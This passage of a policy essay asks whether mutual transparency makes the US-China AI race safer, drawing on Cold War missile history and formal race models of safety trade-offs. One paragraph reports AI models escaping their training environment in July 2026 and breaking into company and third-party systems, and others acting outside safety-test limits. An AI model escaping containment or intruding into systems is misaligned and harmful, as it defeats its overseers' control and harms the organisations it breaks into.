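The evidence is weaker for the premise that rivals slow down once they learn the truth. American leaders knew by the autumn of 1961 that they were well ahead of the Soviet Union, but the United States still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main intercontinental type. According to Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, the final force was a tenth of the 10,000 that the head of Strategic Air Command had pressed for.

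One explanation is that planners were worried about the future. The September 1961 estimate was reassuring about that year, but its analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. In a 1967 speech in San Francisco, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the United States had built up its forces as insurance because it could not be sure what the Soviet Union would do. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed so many weapons.

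McNamara was defending his own decisions, and the timing only partly supports him. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), dated that March, found no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to exceed or even match the United States in the number of intercontinental weapons. McNamara settled on the final total of 1,000 Minutemen late in 1964. By then he had information about Soviet plans as well as Soviet launchers, though he couldn't be sure the information would stay true.

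Domestic politics was probably important too. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind in missiles, and factories, bases and careers already depended on the programme. The journalist David Halberstam later told a story in which White House advisers argued that 450 missiles would do as much good as the 950 McNamara wanted. McNamara agreed but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. Verified information about the Soviet Union would not have done much to ease that political pressure.

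Or American leaders may have wanted to stay ahead. In the reasoning Jervis describes, having more missiles matters in a confrontation if either side believes it does, because that side will be bolder. Allies may also treat the number of missiles as a sign of whether a country is still willing to lead. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe as well as itself, which took more than the ability to survive a Soviet attack. A government that wants superiority would not treat the discovery of a large lead as a reason to give up that lead.

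These motives overlapped, and the declassified estimates aren't enough to separate them. Insurance explains the decisions of 1961 fairly well, while those of 1964 look more like politics and a wish to stay ahead. The satellite photographs may still have helped, because without them McNamara would have found it harder to turn down generals who wanted thousands more missiles. So the premise about slowing down should be weakened to say that verified facts remove one reason for racing, and slow the race noticeably only if that reason was important. It may not be important with AI, since American companies would still build data centres for their customers even if China proved tomorrow that it was three years behind.

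In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union, so Khrushchev knew his bluff had failed. Some historians think this helped persuade him to put medium-range missiles in Cuba the following year, to make up quickly for the intercontinental ones he lacked. A much larger Soviet build-up followed, reaching 1,527 intercontinental launchers in October 1972, according to a declassified estimate posted by The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasters in the 1960s had not recognised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. The American build-up, which McNamara intended as insurance against a large Soviet force, may have helped bring that force about.

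### Seeing weapons without seeing intentions

This history points to a more general objection, that a government can know what a rival has without knowing what it wants. Jervis gives an example from 1930, when the American and Japanese governments were negotiating limits on heavy cruisers. Japan wanted to have 70 per cent as many as the United States, which insisted on 60. Japan's spokesman said that a limit of 60 per cent would let the Americans attack, and that the Japanese public would think they wanted to keep that option. Both governments knew exactly how many ships they were discussing, and the numbers made Japan more suspicious.

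Sometimes such suspicions are right. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming only for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. Cold War analysts often did not ask that question about the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* admits that American estimates concentrated on Soviet capabilities, and that analysts more often assumed than stated their judgements about intentions.

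Jervis accepts that even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a rival won't become aggressive later. He still thinks it helps, because it relieves immediate fears and gives warning if the rival starts to prepare an attack. If a state can count on a year's warning, it can safely trust its rival more than it could with a week's.

Two other American political scientists, Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser, reply that a state can reveal its intentions by doing something that a peaceful state would find worthwhile and an aggressive one would not. Glaser's examples include arms control, relying on defensive weapons and not building weapons that the state could easily build. Kydd calls such gestures costly signals and works out how large they have to be.

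Suppose a state is deciding whether to scrap some missiles. A peaceful state that wanted them only as insurance would lose 10 points by scrapping them, while an aggressive state that had plans for them would lose 30. Either would gain 20 if its rival relaxed. Only a peaceful state would scrap the missiles, so the rival would learn which kind it faces. But if the offer were to scrap only half as many, an aggressive state would lose just 15 and would fake the gesture to gain 20, so the rival couldn't tell the two apart. These invented numbers show why rivals often don't believe small gestures.

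Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 soldiers and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade the West would have been unlikely to give up the tanks it needed, and Western leaders who had distrusted his speeches began to change their minds.

These gestures depend on verification, since scrapping missiles won't reassure a rival that suspects they are in storage. They are also risky, because a state that weakens itself to reassure a rival will regret it if the rival turns out to be aggressive. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s were so anxious not to provoke an insecure Germany that they tried to conciliate Hitler.

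With AI, it is hard to find a gesture that would hurt an aggressor much more than it would hurt a peaceful state. Capping the size of training runs would hurt both, because bigger models are useful for medicine and business as well as for war. Publishing the software flaws that a model finds, so that everyone can fix them, might work better. A state that wants to break into foreign networks would lose its best tools, while one that only wants to protect its own networks would lose very little. But rivals would have to believe that the state was publishing every flaw it found, and it could easily withhold the most useful ones.

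### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps applies the security dilemma to AI in her chapter in Kreps et al. She thinks the dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. During that period, governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to it. They then assume the worst, and some may strike before they fall further behind. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. Faster progress would shorten the dangerous period if rivals could observe it.

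Kreps also expects AGI to help, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis, for example by estimating how a blockade would affect each side's economy or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. If rivals ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misjudge one another. She concedes that a shared system could lead all of its users to make the same mistake, and that leaders might trust it too much.

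Her argument depends on what she calls a "moderate level of transparency", in which states reveal test results and the scale of training but keep designs private. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' energy use. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. She therefore proposes small steps that each side can check. Jervis recommends much the same for cooperation in general, because a state that loses out at one small step hasn't lost very much.

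Kreps's argument depends mostly on transparency. A fast, hidden race would be worse than a slow one, and she doesn't claim otherwise. She says less about a slow, transparent race, which might be the safest of all. Her historical comparison doesn't favour speed either. Fast Soviet progress in the mid-1950s led analysts to imagine many more weapons behind each new aircraft or missile test, which helped create the uncertainty about Soviet missiles that satellites later reduced.

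Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues nearly the opposite in the same collection. He agrees that rivals may assume the worst about each other's AI, but he thinks speed is itself dangerous because developers in a hurry are tempted to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also points out that companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but argues that they don't explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with obvious faults.

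Speed also leaves governments less time to think. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone can stop it. A government might also attack on incomplete information because it believes a rival will be able to disable its nuclear weapons within weeks. During the Cold War, the two sides had years to develop deterrence, hotlines and regular talks. Brundage therefore wants common safety and security standards, a way to verify that everyone follows them, and incentives to take part. Like Kreps, he wants rivals to be more transparent with each other, but he would not speed anything up to achieve that.

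Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about how long the period of uncertainty will last. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. As of late 2026, many forecasters expect roughly that kind of AI within a few years, although some expert panels still give dates in the 2040s or later.

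The case for speeding up is much weaker if AGI is already close. Suppose the murky period before AGI carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Over 20 years this adds up to about 33 per cent, so cutting the period to 10 years would be worth it even if haste raised the yearly risk to 3 per cent. If AGI is only three years away, the total is about 6 per cent. Getting there in two years would save about 2 percentage points, and the same rise in yearly risk would cancel that gain. These figures are invented, but with any realistic figures, there is less to gain from rushing when the murky period is shorter.

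A shorter wait also leaves less time to build the transparency that Kreps assumes. The United States took about six years to get from the air display of 1955 to the corrected missile estimate of 1961, even with spy planes, a new kind of satellite and a spy in the Soviet military. If AGI arrives in two or three years, it may well arrive before the United States and China have any reliable way to observe each other's progress. The uncertainty might continue even after that, because a government that had built AGI in secret could keep it secret.

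## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Learning more about a rival can bring bad news as well as good. American satellites showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the Air Force had feared. But a state that gets a clear view of a rival's AI may find the rival right behind it, and may then give up some safety to stay ahead. Two formal models of this choice lead to different conclusions about whether competitors are safer when they know each other's capabilities.

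### A race that the best performer always wins

The older model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, who concluded that more information makes an AI race more dangerous. With two competitors, the race works as follows:

1. Chance gives each state a capability, x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each state chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
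3. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is x − s. The state with the higher performance builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

Enmity, η, is how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. At 0 the state doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The range μ determines how much capability matters relative to reducing safety. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a state's performance, which can overturn almost any lead if μ is 1 but only the smaller ones if μ is 3.

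Armstrong and colleagues solve for the equilibrium at three levels of information. In the first, neither state knows any capability, including its own, so both choose the same level of safety and each wins half the time. If one state cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. But disaster also becomes more likely in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance at s = μ/(2η), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1.

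With private information, a state knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. It chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. Weak states take the biggest risks because the extra danger matters to them only if they win, which is unlikely.

With public information, both states know both capabilities, and the leader chooses a safety equal to the gap between them divided by η, again up to a maximum of 1. This is the highest safety at which the follower has no reason to overtake. If η is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05, which would be worth about 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.1 × 0.5, or also 0.05, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the gap is only 0.09, the leader chooses a safety of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

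Disclosure can therefore help or hurt a great deal, depending on what it reveals. Suppose two states have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.1, and η is still 0.9. With private information, the leader chooses a safety of 0.53 because it doesn't know how weak its rival is. With public information, it chooses complete safety. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.45 instead, the leader's safety is 0.79 with private information and about 0.06 with public information.

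### Averaging over all the possible gaps

To compare private with public information as policies, we have to average over every pair of capabilities that chance might produce.

With private information, the more capable state always wins. The higher of two random capabilities is x with density 2x/μ², so the average chance of disaster is:

- 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) if μ is at most 1 + η
- (1 + η)²/(3μ²) if μ is larger

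With public information, only the gap matters. The gap has density 2(μ − gap)/μ², so small gaps are more common than large ones. Weighting 1 − gap/η by this density and integrating over gaps from 0 to η gives η/μ − η²/(3μ²) when μ ≥ η.

For η = 0.9 and μ = 1, the private risk is 1 − 2/5.7, or 65 per cent, and the public risk is 0.90 − 0.27, or 63 per cent. For μ = 3, the private risk is 3.61/27, or 13 per cent, and the public risk is 0.30 − 0.03, or 27 per cent. The table adds two intermediate values of μ, and the case in which neither state knows anything.

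| Range of capabilities (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

At μ = 3, public information leads to disaster more often than private information because close races are more common than races between two weak states. A race is dangerous under private information only if both capabilities are below 1.9 (40 per cent of races), but under public information it is dangerous whenever the gap between them is below 0.9 (51 per cent). States that know they are close also behave more recklessly, so the average chance of disaster in the dangerous races is slightly over one in two with public information, compared with one in three with private information.

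Lower enmity favours openness. At η = 0.3 and μ = 1, the public risk is 27 per cent and the private risk 49 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this too, so even in their model more information isn't always worse. They also looked at races with more competitors. Going from two competitors to five raises the public risk from 63 to 81 per cent at μ = 1 and η = 0.9, because the leader is more likely to have someone close behind.

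The no-information case is always the safest in the model, but it has little practical value because it would require a government to avoid finding out how good its own AI is. A government that knew so little about its systems would probably not know how to make them safe either, although the model assumes it can choose its exact level of safety without testing anything.

### Adding luck to the race

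In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the tiniest lead in performance guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They write a state's performance as k = x − s, as before, but give state i a probability of winning against state j of

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

The number m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

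Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private information is more dangerous than public information when decisiveness is moderate, and less dangerous when it is high. In their main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the switch happens at a decisiveness of m = 6. When m is close to 0, the race is perfectly safe in both cases because cutting corners hardly helps anyone win.

Two equally capable states show why luck helps so much when the race is close. Each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety s by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs, so the state gains mηsε/4 from the cut and, as before, loses ε/2 from the extra danger. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(mη), so at η = 0.9 each state's safety is 0.11 if m is 20, 0.37 if m is 6 and 0.74 if m is 3. In the older model, two equal states that knew they were equal would take no precautions.

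Luck makes states more cautious, but less so when they can't see each other's positions. A weak state that can't see its rival's position doesn't know whether it is hopelessly behind or nearly level, so it keeps cutting corners on safety. If it could see that it was far behind, it would know that cutting corners was unlikely to win it the race. Luck also adds danger, whether information is private or public, because it lets reckless states win from behind more often. With public information, though, the increase in caution soon outweighs this danger.

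The paper also gives a condition for when public information is the riskier of the two at unlimited decisiveness, but the version published online in 2023 appears to misstate it as μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η). Comparing the two risk formulas for large μ gives a square where the paper has a cube, and even the corrected condition applies only when η is below about 0.62. At η = 0.9, the printed condition gives a threshold of μ = 2.84, but the true threshold is about 1.44. At μ = 2, public information is already riskier, with a risk of 38 per cent compared with 30 per cent.

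That is the value in the paper's simulation, so as decisiveness grows without limit, the public and private risks there become almost identical, at 49.5 per cent each. Openness does more harm when decisiveness is high but not unlimited. At m = 20, the public risk is about 55 per cent, while the private risk never rises above 49.5. This doesn't affect the paper's main conclusion, but it means the older model isn't always the worst case for openness.

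Nobody can measure m for a real race. If m were 6 and two states were equally capable, a state that gave up half its safety would beat one that gave up none 95 per cent of the time. That seems too high for most of the AI race so far, in which computing power, talent and new ideas also matter a great deal. It might be realistic for a final sprint, if two projects were weeks apart and one could win by skipping its last month of testing.

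Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same work, also suggest that a race is more decisive if states mostly advance by adding computing power to known methods, and less so if they are still searching for the right algorithm. Openness would then be most useful early on, while nobody knows what will work. States might want to stop sharing information near the end, when their rivals would be most anxious to see what they were doing.

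In the basic model, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an extension in which the loser's matter too, as they would if followers were also testing dangerous systems. Each state then bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit, so it takes fewer precautions. In the no-information case with η = 0.9, splitting responsibility equally lowers each state's safety by 45 per cent, unless its safety was high enough to hit the maximum. The effect on risk is similar with public information. This version is probably closer to the AI race than the basic one, because a laboratory that has nearly caught up can cause a disaster without winning.

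### Sputnik, South Africa and two other cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, one for each combination of information and gap:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Public information** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| **Private information** | Low risk: South Africa's bomb | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |

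#### Sputnik

Before October 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew the other was working on a satellite. American officials underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority for the American satellite project, Vanguard, which had fallen behind schedule. On 4 October the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit. The satellite broadcast a radio signal that amateurs around the world could pick up, so people did not have to rely on the Soviet government's word that it was in orbit.

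Eisenhower made Vanguard a priority again. In December, with the press watching, its team tried to launch a satellite on a flight planned as the first test of the complete rocket. The rocket rose about a metre, fell back and exploded. A separate army team put the first American satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. The competition then grew into the race to the Moon, and between 1964 and 1966 NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget.

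This is a good example of public evidence speeding up a race. It is a weaker example of states sacrificing safety in a way that endangers everyone, since a rocket that explodes on its launch pad doesn't threaten other countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was less risky than many others, but mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as evidence that it wasn't harmless. Challenger was lost in 1986, though, long after the race to the Moon had ended. The Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground, would fit their argument better.

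Americans also learned from Sputnik that they were behind, which isn't quite the same as learning that the race was close. The rocket that carried Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, so Americans could see that the missile worked but not how many the Soviet Union had. The launch is therefore part of both the paper's example of public information and its example of private information. A government that proves it has one impressive AI system could likewise leave its rivals certain that the technology works but guessing at how much of it the government has.

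#### South Africa

South Africa began working on nuclear weapons in 1971 and put secrecy ahead of speed and deterrence. Neither superpower wanted it to have the bomb, and it risked isolation or worse if they found out. The United States became suspicious when South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, and stopped selling it nuclear fuel. South Africa still completed its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, then dismantled them all in 1990 and 1991. The paper calls the first one thermonuclear, but all six were fission bombs, which are much simpler.

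Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the secrecy of South Africa's nuclear programme prevented a race, because rivals did not know how far behind they were and other governments did not realise how far the programme had got. The programme was less secret than this suggests. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and international pressure made South Africa abandon the site.

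It's also hard to say who would have raced South Africa if it had been open. Its neighbours could not have built a bomb. The superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads, so they were far ahead of South Africa, although the paper lists this as a case with a small gap. Secrecy may well have spared South Africa sanctions or an attack on its facilities, but those benefits have nothing to do with two evenly matched rivals cutting corners.

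#### The treaty and the missile race

The NPT example has a similar problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most states without nuclear weapons know they are far behind and that racing would be futile, so they accept a treaty that gives them peaceful nuclear technology instead. They name Argentina and Brazil as countries that could have built a bomb and chose not to run the risk. But both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and they settled their rivalry by agreeing in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities. Inspections probably helped, but these neighbours were at about the same level, and the model would predict that openness between such close rivals makes a race more dangerous.

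The missile race fits best, since Americans overestimated a weaker rival and built more missiles because of it, though it is an example of building more weapons rather than building them less carefully.

#### The atomic bomb

The paper uses the Manhattan Project as evidence about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily on the project. It tested the bomb in July 1945, even though some of the physicists still worried a little that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown was very unlikely.

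Greater certainty probably encouraged the United States to hurry. But the country had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at about the same time as decisiveness, and we can't separate their effects in this history. Good news about Germany didn't slow the project down, and the United States carried out its first test two months after Germany surrendered. Einstein, however, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

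### Races in which states can respond

The four cases fit the theory loosely, partly because the real states could improve their technology, change their minds, negotiate or attack, all of which the model rules out. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

One artificial assumption in the older model is that capability stays fixed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let both states learn over time, so a follower can catch up. In each period a state either deploys the technology or waits until it understands it better. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, the risk of disaster falls when the follower catches up, the opposite of the older model's result. They compare this situation to the end of a running race. Runners who are level have a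 good chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may see cheating as the only way to win. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the risk is lower when the gap stays wide.

So learning that a race is close isn't always as alarming as the two earlier models suggest. If neither state would lose much by waiting, learning that they are level may give both a reason to be patient. The worst thing for a state to learn may be that it is slightly behind a rival that is about to finish.

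States in the earlier models also choose their safety only once, so neither can agree to slow down, see whether the other has kept its word, and respond if it hasn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the best system gets ahead of safety research, and it grows as the gap widens. A disaster would end both companies' profits.

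Both companies race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Suppose advancing together at full speed would raise both companies' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half that speed. Keeping pace with safety research then pays better than racing if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 5 per cent a year. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can keep a new system secret for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The authors think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

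With transparency, each side holds back partly because the other would notice and respond if it didn't. This works even when the two sides are level, which makes it a stronger argument for transparency than any in the earlier models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state that learns its rival is level can respond only by cutting corners on safety.

The two sides may need to see each other's actions more than each other's capabilities. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance until they choose to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop as well. If each learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, both may race for ever, and disaster is then certain.

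Faster detection doesn't always help, though. Suppose each company has moderate trust that its rival is rational and not the kind that would never stop. Better monitoring can then tempt each to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, instead of stopping first. This can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Even faster detection restores it. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse for a time, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build up verification gradually.

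Two further models give states more choices. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager let the leader share some of its discoveries if the follower gives up one kind of technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets two states either race to superintelligence or pause, and works out how damaging an uncontrolled system would have to be for pausing to serve their own interests. If a deal is possible, even learning that a rival is equally advanced could be useful, because both states would then know they have something to bargain over.

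### How people behave when they fall behind

All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave, using more than 300 participants in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice added to a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

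The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponents' behaviour did. In the most detailed analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although the evidence was less consistent.

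These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and every player could see how the race was going, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if they hadn't known. Also, only the player who took a risk could be harmed by it, whereas the models centre on a shared disaster. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a state will slow down when it learns it is behind. It also suggests that evidence of a rival's safe behaviour could be more reassuring than evidence of its capability.

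### Safety that doesn't cost speed

In both of the original models, safety work only slows development. That is sometimes realistic, for example when a company delays a release for more testing. But some safety work makes a system more useful, because customers and armies both want AI that does what they ask. If a state could make its AI completely safe with only a small loss of performance, it would gain little by skimping on safety, even in a close race, and publishing both sides' capabilities would do much less harm.

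Safety research can also backfire. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the overall risk, because states then deploy more dangerous versions that they would otherwise have avoided. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, and sooner when enmity is high.

### When a wide gap is not calming

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the case for openness depends on the follower letting the leader win safely once it sees that the gap is too wide to close. But the model leaves out war, sabotage and spying, which a follower certain of losing would have the strongest reason to try.

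The models also treat enmity as a fixed number that both sides know, although real states are often unsure of each other's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this uncertainty in a case where one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI and its rival doesn't know whether that state would use the advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty.

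## How much the United States and China can see of each other's AI

The United States and China each know part of what the other's AI can do, while models of AI races usually treat a rival's capability as either known or unknown. Each country can test the systems that the other's companies sell or give away, often on the day they appear, but has to guess what those companies and their government have not released.

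### What outsiders can observe

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their best models. Anyone can download these models and measure what they do, so American officials don't have to rely on the companies' claims. This is already close to verified transparency for released models, although no treaty requires it.

Leading American companies mostly keep their model weights private, and several refuse to serve customers in China, but Chinese engineers get access anyway. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies allegedly wanted to train their own models on the answers, but anyone collecting so many exchanges would also learn a lot about what Claude could do.

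Research papers reveal some of the methods used to build AI models. DeepSeek has described its training in unusual detail, while American companies tend to publish long safety reports on new models but say little about how they made them.

Chip sales give a rough idea of how much computing power China has. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Licence records don't cover smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, collected estimates of the number smuggled in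 2024, which ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Commerce Department moved to restrict the foreign rentals in November 2026. These restrictions may slow China down, but if it relies more on its own chips, its computing power will be harder for American officials to count.

Satellites can photograph data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much power a site can use partly by counting the cooling equipment outside it. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts. The site then holds about 70,000 chips. If they are similar to Nvidia's H100 and run at 40 per cent of their top speed, they can do about 2 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days. That is a rough ceiling on any training run there in that time, but an analyst can't tell from it whether the site did one huge run, twenty small ones or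 spent the whole time answering customers' questions.

### What stays out of sight

Unreleased models are the biggest gap in what each country can see of the other's AI. A company may use a new model internally for months before selling it, and a government might never announce one. Better algorithms are also hard to see, because a laboratory that learns to train the same model with half the computing power looks the same in satellite images.

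Military use of AI is only partly visible. Researchers at CSET found 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. Such notices show what a military wants to buy but not whether the technology works, and a military is unlikely to publish notices for its most sensitive projects.

Accidents sometimes reveal abilities that nobody had announced. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, several OpenAI models escaped in July 2026 from the closed setting where the company was training them, then broke into the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 also acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. A foreign intelligence agency could learn a good deal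 from such reports, but only about systems that got out and were noticed.

Each government knows more about its own country's AI companies than about the other's. The Trump administration has a nominally voluntary system for reviewing American models before release, and Chinese companies have to register public AI services with the country's internet regulator. So an American official who has seen an unreleased American model may compare it with the best Chinese model on the market and conclude that the American lead is longer than it is.

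### How far behind China is

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, conducts the main American government evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. In May 2026 it put a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's own technical report had put the gap at three to six months.

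Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Stanford University's AI Index compared the scores that models earn when people pick which of two anonymous answers they prefer. By that measure, the American lead shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. But Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese company behind the GLM models, said in January 2026 that the gap might be widening. Companies in both countries have released stronger models since these estimates.

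The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Two models may answer everyday questions about equally well even though only one can repair a large program, so the gap tends to look smaller in people's preferences than on hard technical tasks. Results also depend on who picks the questions. A developer can report the tests on which its model does best, and published questions may have been in the model's training data. An outside evaluator can use questions it has kept private.

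Converting a difference in scores into months also requires knowing how fast scores have been rising. Suppose a Chinese model scores 20 points below the best American one. China is four months behind if the best American score has been rising by five points a month, but ten months behind if it has been rising by two. When progress speeds up, a follower can also stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capabilities grows.

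People also confuse the gap in AI models with the gap in chips. When Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind", he was talking about its chips. A country can be years behind in making chips but only months behind in AI models if it buys, rents or smuggles enough chips and uses them well.

All of these figures compare public models. If strategy depends on each side's best systems, the relevant gap is the public gap plus the time American companies hold back their models, minus the time Chinese companies hold back theirs. The table starts from a public gap of eight months and uses hypothetical delays.

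| American delay before release | Chinese delay before release | Gap between the best internal models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1 month | 12 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 3 months |

The first row is probably nearest the truth for companies. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding software flaws. Chinese companies have less computing power to spare for models they don't sell, and they have often used quick, open releases to win users abroad. But this is a guess from commercial incentives, and a secret Chinese state project would make it wrong. The public gap is uncertain by a few months, while the internal gap could plausibly be a year or almost nothing, a difference that matters a lot in the race models.

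### DeepSeek as a test of surprise

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several tests. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. Many Americans concluded that China had caught up in secret.

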